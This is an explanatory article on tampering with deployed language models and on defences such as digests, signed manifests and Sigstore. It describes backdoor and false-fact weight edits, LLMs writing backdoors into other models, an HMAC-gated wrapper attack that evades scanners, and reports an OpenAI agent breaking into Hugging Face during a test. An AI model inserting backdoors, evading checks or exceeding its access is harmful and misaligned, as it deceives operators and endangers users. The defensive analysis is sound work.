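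In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58.7 million numbers, which is about 0.7% of the model. At two bytes per number, the edit alters up to 117 megabytes out of roughly 16 gigabytes. The lists u and v together contain only 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes, so an intruder can send just these lists to the server and have a short script there do the addition. The file's length and header stay the same, and if the model is split into shards, only the shard that contains W changes.

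### PoisonGPT and the medical study

In the first widely known demonstration, in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they used ROME to change the model's answer for the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" to "Yuri Gagarin". The edited model gave this false answer but answered another question correctly. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they publicly admitted what it contained. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Huynh later told a reporter that the model was essentially the original apart from the moon landing.

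The model could easily pass a toxicity benchmark, which has little to do with moon landings, and Mithril was promoting a product for proving where models come from. Still, a hub that screened uploads only by benchmark score would have accepted the model. The misspelt name is a separate trick, and checking a file's digest helps against it only if the digest comes from the real publisher.

A backdoor is harder to insert than a false fact because the trigger has to work whatever text surrounds it. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BadEdit, a 2024 method, dealt with this by using several keys for the same trigger and including clean examples to protect normal answers. The method worked on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. The experiments were mostly on classification, edited facts and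 the sentiment of generated dialogue, so it is unclear how well the method works for more complex writing.

Han and colleagues tested false facts on a larger scale. They used GPT-4o to prepare 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar, and 5,125 prompts to test them. They edited GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a medical model based on Llama 2. Each edit changed one feed-forward matrix, which they say is 1.1% of the weights. The false completions became much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompts. After they edited GPT-J to present nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar, its answers to other questions about the drug repeated the claim. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change.

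Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the American medical licensing exam. After the edits, Llama-3-8B gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time. This figure counts all changed answers, not only newly wrong ones. The same technique weakened the model's refusals, raising the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 2% to 58%. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and they caution that the results may not apply to larger ones.

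### Language models as weight editors

In these demonstrations, people chose the editing method. In November 2026, several research groups reported leaving that choice to a general language model, an approach known as weight-space programming. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), a paper on backdoors triggered by images, credits the idea to Takehi and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small model to improve its mathematics. It also describes how Penha used Google's Gemini to make the same small model answer a harmless question about the weather with an attacker's chosen reply.

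In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, to edit three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. The three models had to label film or business reviews as positive or negative. The instructions called for a backdoor that made them label positive reviews as negative when a single § followed the word "Sentiment:", but not when the symbol was a near miss such as §§. DeepSeek had no training tools and no hint about which layer to change, but it could test its edits on a graphics card and see the scores.

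In 18 runs, the trigger flipped an average of 99.2% of positive reviews of the type used for editing and 97.6% of the other type. A run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. The first attempts also reacted strongly to near misses, with error rates on the worst of them rising by 25 to 55 percentage points, but several revisions reduced the increase to less than 4 points. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores, although one edit to a middle layer lowered the score on a mathematics test by 6.25 points.

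The editor found two quite different solutions. In one run, it made a rank-one update to SmolLM3-3B that changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million numbers in a matrix but changed the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size, by only 0.54%. In another, it altered a single neuron of Llama-3.2-1B by changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights. The altered Llama model labelled 99.8% of positive film reviews as negative when the trigger was present, and its scores on clean reviews and the mathematics test did not change.

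In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave their editors less help. The editors saw the weights and a description of the backdoor, but had no test data and could not run the target model. One target was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned to sort news articles, and the backdoor was meant to make it label any article ending in "flag" as sport. Of five editors, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and the trigger worked on all 1,710 test articles, while accuracy on normal articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The other four editors' backdoors worked at most 3.45% of the time. All five editors successfully backdoored a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, for which Astra needed to change only six weights.

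DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the editors that failed on the news model, and its edit also cut normal accuracy to 75.52%. Its success in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that being able to test and retry matters a great deal, although the target models and tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues do not have complete records of every attempt, so their results show that such edits can work but not how often they do.

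Both studies used small target models and simple tasks, so the success rates may not carry over to a large chatbot. Both also assume that the attacker can already write to the weights. An attacker with that access may no longer need to know much about neural networks.

### Whether direct edits leave clear traces

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights below poisoned training data because they consider such changes easier to detect. Their examples are pruning and adding random noise. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the zeros are conspicuous in the file. Random noise sharply raises the loss, a measure of prediction error that developers record for each checkpoint.

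The argument is convincing for those two attacks, but it does not cover targeted edits. Adding uvᵀ leaves no obvious pattern of zeros and need not raise the loss noticeably. Han and colleagues found no change in perplexity, and Liu and colleagues found an average increase of 0.43%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 0.43% increase means the loss rose by about 0.004. A developer could perhaps detect that by repeating exactly the same test on a saved checkpoint, but comparing digests would take less computation and be more certain.

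Targeted edits can leave other traces. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an edit strong enough to force a new answer should be concentrated in the strongest pieces. They used ROME to insert false facts into four models, then removed the 11 to 15 strongest pieces of the edited matrix. This required neither the original weights nor knowledge of the false fact. The table gives results close to the best for each model.

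| Model | Original answer restored | False answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J-6B | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

They also trained models to name the false answer from the edited matrix alone, with 88% to 99% accuracy. So the claim about clear traces is partly true even for targeted edits. But the repair worked less well on the newer models, and the main tests used single facts inserted with published methods. An attacker who knew about this kind of analysis might design an edit to avoid it. The experiments do not show whether the analysis would find something like the single-neuron backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B.

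A stronger reason to rank data poisoning higher is that outsiders can put poisoned text on the public internet without breaking into anything, while editing weights requires write access. That ranking makes sense for a developer still training a model. The hospital's model is already trained, and an intruder on the server can only alter or replace the files there, so editing or swapping the weights is the more relevant threat.

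Banerjee and Aarne take model swaps seriously and recommend checksums of the weights, signed checkpoints and a provenance check at each stage of development. These checks would also detect a targeted edit, so Banerjee and Aarne's low ranking of direct changes does little harm if developers follow this advice for every copy.

### Why test scores miss what a digest catches

A behavioural test covers only a sample of possible inputs. If an edit affects one in a million of the questions people might ask, a benchmark of 10,000 random questions would miss it about 99% of the time (0.999999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.99). Triggers are even harder to find by chance. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token triggers, and testing a similar trigger may not reveal the edit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the edited models labelled at most 9.4% of positive reviews as negative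 on average when given a near match to the trigger, compared with 98.4% for the exact trigger.

Overall scores can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. When Liu and colleagues tested edited versions of Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary reviews of a type not used for editing, an average of 46.5 answers changed per test set, but accuracy moved by only 0.09 percentage points because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Comparing the answers one by one with the original model's would have revealed the changes, but anyone who has the original can compare the files instead.

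According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, security researchers have not agreed on a practical defence against backdoors that works at scale. An operator with a reliable reference digest can avoid much of this problem, because even an edit of six weights would change the file's digest. Checking that a file is the one the maker released is far easier than checking it for a backdoor.

Han and colleagues propose checking a medical model's hash against a reference hash from the official hub. They acknowledge that this would need a dedicated tracking system and has not been extensively tested in practice. Behavioural tests are still needed to find faults that were already in the model when its maker released it.

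If the digests differ, an operator who has a clean copy can subtract its weights from the suspect ones to see what changed. A rank-one edit changes only one matrix, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list, v, apart from rounding. By contrast, Wang and colleagues changed 99.84% of the weights when they inserted their news backdoor by fine-tuning the whole model.

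## Altered prompts, templates, scripts and packages around the model

An intruder can make the hospital's model give doctors a wrong dose by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which the model reads before every letter it summarises. Every digest of the weights would still match the laboratory's. The table lists the parts around the weights that someone could alter, and what an operator has to put in the manifest to detect the change.

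| Part | What an attacker gains by altering it | What belongs in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions for every conversation | The exact text, even if it is in a database |
| Chat template | Extra or missing text that users don't see | The copy that the server reads |
| Wrapper code | Control over every request and answer | The code and the settings files it reads |
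| Start-up scripts | A different model, or no integrity check | Scripts, start-up commands and environment variables |
| Evaluation scripts | A passing score for a model that should fail | Scripts, test questions, expected answers and pass marks |
| Libraries and tools | Code that runs with the service's permissions | The exact version and digest of each package |

Some of these entries are not files. If a system prompt is stored in a database, for example, the operator needs a small program that fetches the text and hashes it. If the application inserts the date or a patient's name before sending the prompt, the program should hash the text before they are inserted. Otherwise the digest will change with every new date or name.

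### The system prompt

Editing a system prompt takes no technical skill and can change the model's answers at once. The best-known case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users on the social network X. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, xAI admitted that an employee changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025 so that it would give a set answer on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, cited in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

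Grok's replies were public, so users soon noticed, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The hospital model's replies aren't public, so a subtler change to its prompt might last for weeks.

xAI acknowledged that someone had got round its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised further checks on employees' changes and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss. It had blamed an employee once before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources about Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder attributed this to an unapproved prompt change.

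A digest check that used the last approved version as its reference would have caught the May change at the next scan, unless the employee could also replace the reference or switch off the scan. A signature could have prevented the change if the server had refused any prompt without a second person's signature. xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This lets outsiders read the official text, but they can't tell from it whether the running bot uses the same text.

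Digests and signatures don't catch a bad prompt that the company itself has approved. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The directive had probably gone through normal review, in which case its digest would have matched the reference. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Reviewers therefore can't reliably predict the effect of a new sentence by reading it, and need to test the model with it.

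### Chat templates and wrapper code

A chat template is a small program that can contain conditions. An attacker could make it add an instruction about dosage only to conversations that mention a certain drug. The hospital's logs might not show the extra text, because applications often record messages before the server applies the template. Some servers also have a start-up option that replaces the model's own template, so a manifest that covers only the model's folder may list a template that the server doesn't use.

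Wrapper code is the operator's program that builds each prompt, sends it to the model and formats the answer for the user. Anyone who can change it can rewrite answers without touching the model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, three researchers at the University of Central Florida tested an attack that relies on both the wrapper file and a metadata file of settings that the wrapper reads.

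The attacker hides a short invisible marker in the wrapper's text and puts two values in the metadata. The first, a, is an HMAC of the marker, which is a kind of digest that nobody can compute without a secret key, k. The second, h, is the SHA-256 digest of the wrapper, W, after a function N has tidied the spacing and removed the comments. When the system runs, the wrapper computes both values again and changes the model's answer only if

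HMAC<sub>k</sub>(marker) = a and SHA-256(N(W)) = h

The attack uses an integrity check to protect itself. The metadata contains two random-looking strings where a cruder attack would have a readable rule. If an engineer adds a line to the wrapper to log what it does, the digest no longer matches and the wrapper behaves normally.

The researchers tested the attack on fifteen language and image models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4-mini, without changing any weights. A wrapper around each model inserted a harmless banner into the answer, and they counted the attack as successful when the banner reached the final output.

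| Defence | What it examines | Attack success across the fifteen models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 90–100% |
| Metadata inspector | The metadata file | 71–80% |
| Wrapper scanner | The wrapper's text | 69–78% |
| PromptShield | Prompts and answers | 66–76% |
| Signatures on weights and packages only | The signed files | 73–82% |
| Signatures on the whole bundle | Every file, including wrapper and metadata | None, by design |

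The figures for the first four defences look more precise than they are. The wrapper applies its rule in the same way whichever model it surrounds, and the researchers attribute success rates below 100% to the formatting, parsing and filtering of answers. That does not properly explain the result for partial signing. The success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower when the weights were signed, even though signing them has no effect on an unsigned wrapper. The case for signing the whole bundle is logically sound, but it rests more on that logic than on these measurements.

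The secret key also makes the attack harder to carry out. The wrapper needs k to compute the HMAC, and the researchers assume that k arrives separately, for example through an environment variable on the machine that runs the wrapper. An outsider who publishes a wrapper for others to copy can't set that variable on other people's machines, so the full attack suits an insider better. An outsider could still use a simpler version with a readable condition, which also worked in the tests, but anyone who read the file could see the condition.

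An operator would see little sign of the alteration in benchmark scores. Accuracy on a film-review test barely changed, from 91.3% with the clean wrapper to 90.8% with the altered one, because the model's underlying answers remained the same. The wrapper could insert a disclaimer or emphasise part of an answer every time, but it reordered recommendations in only 17% of answers, since many contained no list. The researchers also uploaded a demonstration application containing the full attack to Hugging Face and GitHub, and it triggered no security warnings.

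One proposed defence recomputes the digest of the wrapper around the model while the system runs and compares it with a trusted reference. If the two differ, the system falls back to a neutral output. The system also logs the wrapper's digest with every answer, so an investigator can later work out which answers came from an altered version.

To avoid false alarms from reformatting, this defence hashes the wrapper only after applying N, which strips the spaces at the start of each line. This is risky for Python code, because Python uses those spaces to mark which lines belong to a condition. An attacker could indent the line that removes unsafe answers so that it ran only in rare cases, without changing the digest. A digest of the exact bytes is safer for Python, even if it produces a few more alarms.

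### Start-up and evaluation scripts

A start-up script is an attractive target because it controls the other checks. Changing one line can make it skip the verifier or load weights from another folder. In the second case, a scan of the original folder will still pass because the genuine weights are still there, though unused. The manifest therefore has to cover the script, and the check has to run on the files the script loads.

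Some configuration files can start programs too. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a flaw in the software behind the coding assistant Amazon Q. If a user opened a malicious project folder and agreed to trust it, the assistant could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. AWS fixed the flaw in June 2026, but files like these should still have the same protection as scripts.

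Evaluation scripts also need protection, because someone who can edit the scoring code or the expected answers can make a tampered model pass its tests, and the operator will then deploy it with confidence. An AI agent with write access to its own test could do the same. This is plausible because in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, apparently to steal the solutions.

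### The Hugging Face intrusion

The ExploitGym test requires an agent to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two ways the dataset ran code on a server that processes datasets, through a loader that accepts remote code and through a template in the dataset's configuration. On 27 July the company published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the loader's role differently. According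 to the summary, the dataset made the loader return the contents of local files, including passwords and the program's own source code, and only the template ran code. The template used Jinja2, the template language that Hugging Face's chat templates also use.

From there the agent moved through the company's internal network. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions it took between 9 and 13 July, including those on other companies' systems before it reached Hugging Face.

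In the disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications on the hub). Separately, it said its software supply chain, meaning container images and published packages, "was verified clean".

The first claim means that investigators looked for signs of tampering and found none. It is only as reliable as their logs, and the 17,600 actions are the ones they could recover. A hub would struggle to give stronger assurance about public models that their publishers have not signed.

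The second claim is stronger because verifying something normally means comparing it with a trusted copy. But Hugging Face did not explain in the disclosure what it had compared, or whether the intruder could have accessed the reference digests, so readers cannot check the claim themselves.

The account of 27 July revealed that the agent had got into the company's "source-control supply chain", the systems that manage its own source code. It also said that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". For the models, this was a stronger claim than the earlier report of finding no evidence. Eleven more days of investigation may well justify the firmer wording, but the summary does not explain the change. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) added that it was working with outside advisers,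 including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done in both companies' networks.

A user of the hub can check whether the intrusion changed a particular model. If the hospital recorded a digest of the model's file before 9 July and a fresh download still matches it, the intrusion did not change that file.

### Altered releases with valid signatures

Someone who can write to a company's source code can add malicious code and let the company's own build pipeline package, sign and publish it, without having to tamper with finished files. Hugging Face reported no such release, but attackers have done this to two other makers of AI software.

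In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, that contained an attacker's code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the build system had inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

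The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool whenever a user started the extension, but Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* notes that a syntax error made the call fail. Nudge Security reports that users had downloaded the version and that the commands could have threatened their files and cloud resources. The attack failed because of the attacker's mistake, not because an integrity check stopped it.

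Security researchers reported the change to AWS. In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS described an attempted modification that had not affected any end users. AWS had updated the bulletin by 25 July, and it now acknowledges there that the malicious code went out with the extension. The bulletin does not give a release date for version 1.84.0, so it does not show how long that version was available.

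A digest check would have passed this version, because the official digest was that of the malicious file. A signature from the release pipeline would have been valid for the same reason. AWS later published the SHA-256 digest of version 1.84.0 so that companies could identify remaining copies. Checking for known bad files helps with cleanup, but only after someone has discovered the attack.

The Python package Ultralytics loads and runs image-recognition models such as YOLO11, which is made by the company of the same name. In December 2024, an attacker published four versions of the package containing a program that mines cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identifies the program as XMRig. The attacker wanted the computing power of the machines that ran the package, and did not need to change the model's weights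 to get it.

The attacker published these versions in two ways, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The first two went through the project's real build process on GitHub, which reused a cache (files stored from earlier builds) that the attacker had poisoned. The build took in the malicious code and published the result with a valid attestation, a signed statement of where the package came from. The attacker uploaded the last two versions with an old token that nobody had revoked. Those versions had no attestation and no matching activity in the source repository.

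Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version of the package was available for about 12 hours. A second appeared three and a half hours after the first was removed and was available for one hour, so removing the first had not made the pipeline safe. A third appeared two days later and was available for about 8 hours.

People discovered the attack by comparing the package with its source. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes reports that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and one user complained that the package was using all of a processor's capacity. Comparing the package with PyPI's own digest would not have revealed the alteration. A lockfile would have protected users who stayed on an earlier version, but not those who updated the lockfile to the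 malicious version during those hours.

*PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that PyPI rejected Ultralytics' claim that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. PyPI has the better argument, because the attestation for the first two versions was accurate and the packages did come from the project's build process. It also helped investigators conclude that the code must have entered through the source repository or during the build. The last two versions had no attestation, which was a clear warning sign, but a user's installer could act on it only if it was set up to expect one. PyPI expects attacks with stolen tokens to become less effective once installation tools record where each package should come from.

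Attackers also compromised AI libraries in 2026, including LiteLLM. A larger attack that year reached `mistralai`, the official library for using Mistral's models, and `guardrails-ai`, which checks a model's answers against an operator's rules. The details of this attack come from copilot-autogent's *When Your Safety Layer Gets Compromised*, a blog post of unclear authorship, so they deserve some caution. According to the post, the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported either library. Detection took 20 to 26 minutes, and by then the attack had spread from npm to PyPI. It copied itself into other packages over the following day. The post cites two security firms, which counted 169 and 170 affected npm packages and agreed on the two at PyPI. A signature check that expected an attestation could have stopped uploads made with stolen credentials, but not uploads that came through a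 maker's own pipeline.

PyPI advises publishers to make their pipelines harder to misuse by not sharing caches with the release process and by replacing permanent upload tokens with short-lived credentials. Publishers can also build each release a second time on a separate machine with its own cache, and compare the digests. This would probably have exposed the first two malicious Ultralytics versions, if a clean build always produces the same bytes. It would not have exposed the Amazon Q change, because the malicious code was in the repository and both builds would have included it. Requiring a second person to approve every change before release is a better defence against that kind of attack.

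An operator can't inspect a publisher's pipeline but can wait before installing new releases. A two-day delay would have avoided all three Ultralytics versions whose removal times are known. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and an attacker could exploit it by presenting a malicious release as a fix. Waiting also works only if someone else installs the release earlier and notices the problem.

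## Hashes, manifests and signatures for model files

An operator who waits before installing a new release must still check that the files are the ones the publisher released. A model may consist of a dozen files, and comparing their digests by hand is error-prone. With a signed manifest, a program can compare them all at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the procedure. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published the paper, and staff from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters edited it.

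The publisher's program does the following:

1. It hashes every file, or every portion of a very large file.
2. It writes the file paths and digests into a manifest in canonical form. This means a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest, byte for byte.
3. It computes a root digest from the list, a single value that identifies the whole model.
4. It signs the manifest with a private key.
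5. It publishes the signature alongside the model.

The user's program then works in the other direction:

1. It checks that the signature is valid for the manifest.
2. It checks that the signer is the one the user expects.
3. It recomputes the digests of the files on disk.
4. It compares them with the manifest and rejects the model if anything differs.

The signature check comes first because comparing files with a forged manifest would be worthless.

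### A model with three files

The files in this toy model are too short to work, but anyone can check their digests.

| File | Contents | Start of the SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `{}` | `44136fa355b3678a` |
| `model.safetensors` | `abc` | `ba7816bf8f01cfea` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `hello` | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e` |

The manifest consists of the first and last columns, with the digests written out in full and the files in alphabetical order. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three digests, a simple root digest is SHA-256(d₁d₂d₃), the hash of the three joined together. Changing any file also changes the root.

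If an intruder changes `hello` to `Hello` in `tokenizer.json`, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the intruder also updates the manifest to match, its signature is no longer valid. The intruder can sign the new manifest with a different key, but then the signer is not the one the user expects.

Now suppose the intruder leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, a malicious pickle file called `pytorch_model.bin`. A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest would find all three unchanged and report success, and the loading program might then open the pickle file. The verifier also has to list the files in the folder and reject any that have no entry in the manifest.

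Some exceptions to a signature check are hard to avoid. IBM's *signature verification*, the instructions for checking its Granite language models, tells users to ignore `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which belong to the download tool rather than the model. An intruder can put anything in an ignored folder without making the check fail, so the list of exceptions should be short and the server should never load ignored files.

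Verification should also fail if a file has been deleted. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing a Granite model and then removing `config.json`. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature was still valid and the problem was a missing file. Naming the missing file would be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to take a service down.

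### Why one signature covers all the files

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, as some Linux distributions do with their packages. Red Hat points out that users could then mix files from different releases. An intruder could do this deliberately, for example by combining the new weights with last year's chat template, which lacked an important instruction. Both files would have valid signatures from the publisher. Separate signatures also wouldn't reveal a missing file. A single signed manifest prevents both problems because it specifies which files belong together.

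The publisher could also pack everything into one archive and sign that, but changing a line of the configuration would then require rehashing and redistributing the whole archive. With a manifest, the publisher rehashes only the changed file and signs a new list. The usual hash functions process a file a little at a time, so a program checking a large archive has to read every byte but doesn't have to load the whole archive into memory, contrary to Red Hat's claim.

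Hashing a large model can be slow. SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so several processor cores can't share the work of computing a single digest. If the publisher records a separate digest for each portion of the file, the cores can hash the portions in parallel. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes. One core hashing half a gigabyte per second would take about four and a half minutes. Sixteen cores would take about 16 seconds, as long as the disk can deliver 8 gigabytes per second. The signed statement also has to record how the publisher divided the files, so that the verifier can divide them the same way.

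Separate digests also allow partial checks. CoSAI gives the example of a repository that offers the same model in several formats when a user needs only one. A hospital that uses the safetensors files can skip verifying the pickle copies. It should then delete those copies, because they are unchecked and a library might still load them.

### The OpenSSF format and its keys

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brings together companies that depend on open-source software, developed a standard format for these signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format. The format works for any type of model because the signature is in a separate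 file and the model's own files don't change.

The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists the path and digest of each file. Around it is an envelope that holds the statement together with the signature. The outer layer, called a bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name. Publishers can choose between several kinds of key:

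| Option | What the publisher has to protect | What the user has to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The private key | The publisher's public key |
| Self-signed certificate | The private key | The publisher's certificate |
| Certificate from an authority | The private key | The authority's certificate and the publisher's name |
| Sigstore | The account or build system that signs | The account's name and who runs the login service |

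According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, CERN's copy of the software's documentation, publishers can also sign with a hardware key device. An intruder on the signing server might still be able to use the device, but normally can't copy the key.

Users neglect the right-hand column. Red Hat notes that the bundle can contain the public key. Anyone can sign a tampered model with their own key and put the matching public key in the bundle, and a verifier that trusts the enclosed key will accept the signature.

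### Sigstore and its public log

Sigstore, a free service run as an open-source project, lets publishers sign models without keeping a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example at GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Build systems can also log in, and their certificates name the build process instead of a person. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log and cannot remove entries from it unnoticed.

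The certificate soon expires, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature years later. The bundle includes proof that the signature is in the log, and the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also lets a publisher find signatures that it did not make. If someone takes over an employee's account and signs a tampered model, the signature will verify, but it has to appear in the public log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the software's download page, tells publishers to monitor the log for their own names. Users can't do this for them because only publishers know which signatures they meant to make. According to the same page, Sigstore was developing a program to automate the monitoring.

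A rogue insider can still release a model that appears to come from the company, and users may install it before anyone reads Sigstore's log. The Sigstore project, however, claims that the log stops such releases. A company can run a private Sigstore service to keep its signing activity confidential, but outsiders then can't spot unusual activity.

The public log ensures that everyone sees the same entries, provided that people compare copies of it, but it does not ensure that every user gets the same model, as Google claims it does. Someone who controls the publisher's account could sign two versions, record both, and send one to most customers and the other to the hospital. Each version would pass verification. The two log entries would be evidence of what happened, but the hospital would find out only by comparing its root digest with another customer's or with one the publisher had announced.

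### What a signed claim says about a model

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign:

| Claim | Form | Example for the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | These are the files the laboratory released |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I | The laboratory fine-tuned this base model on these letters |
| Property | Model X has property P | The model scored 91% on a test of medical summaries |

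Every such claim ends, in effect, with "as attested by identity A". Users decide for themselves whether to believe A, and CoSAI advises them to reduce their trust in anyone found to have signed something false.

That advice works only if someone discovers that a claim is false, and some claims are much easier to test than others. Any user can recompute a digest. The hospital can repeat a test of medical summaries if the laboratory publishes the questions, although a model with a backdoor may still achieve the reported score. Claims about training are the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

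A signature can help a publisher show that someone else altered a model, but the publisher's valid signature on a faulty file is evidence against the publisher. CoSAI's claim that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" is therefore wrong.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for labels that record how someone made or edited a photograph, offers another format. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to attach such a label, called a Content Credential, to a model. Most model files can't contain a Content Credential, so it goes in a separate file that also includes the digest of each model file.

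C2PA's format is strongest at recording what a model was made from. It treats each input as an "ingredient", so the record for a fine-tuned model lists its base model and fine-tuning data, the record for a checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint, and the record for an adapter lists its base model. An operator could follow these records back through several companies. CoSAI considers C2PA's format more elaborate than signing a model requires and recommends OpenSSF's format, which is reasonable for an operator who only needs to know whether the files have changed.

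One example in C2PA's guidance hashes a model's weights with SHA-1, an older hash function. It should not be copied, because in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A dishonest publisher could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a digest, have the first approved and later substitute the second.

### When to sign and when to verify

CoSAI advises publishers to sign model files as soon as they create them. If a publisher signs only at publication, an insider can alter the model between the end of training and the signing, and the signature will cover the altered files. CoSAI suggests signing again at publication, which also confirms that the release went through the proper process.

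Users should verify model files right after downloading them and again just before loading them into memory. The first check catches a bad download before anyone builds on it. The second catches changes made on the hospital's own disk and shortens the time between check and use. At half a gigabyte per second, the second check would add about half a minute to each start for the 14-gigabyte model in the first section.

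Few serving systems do this by themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual work. The closest it comes to describing an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. When an operator labels a job, the add-on inserts a verification step that must finish before the model server starts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the add-on and supplies a sample model for trying it.

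The weak point of this design is the label. If an administrator forgets it or an AI agent removes it, the server starts without a check or an error message. Blocking any model server that lacks the label from starting would be safer.

### Whether signing removes the risk of a malicious hub

CoSAI states that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. This would be valuable because most operators get their models from a hub. The claim is true only for users who require a signature, check it on their own machine and know beforehand whose it should be. Otherwise, the hub can still pass off an altered model as the original.

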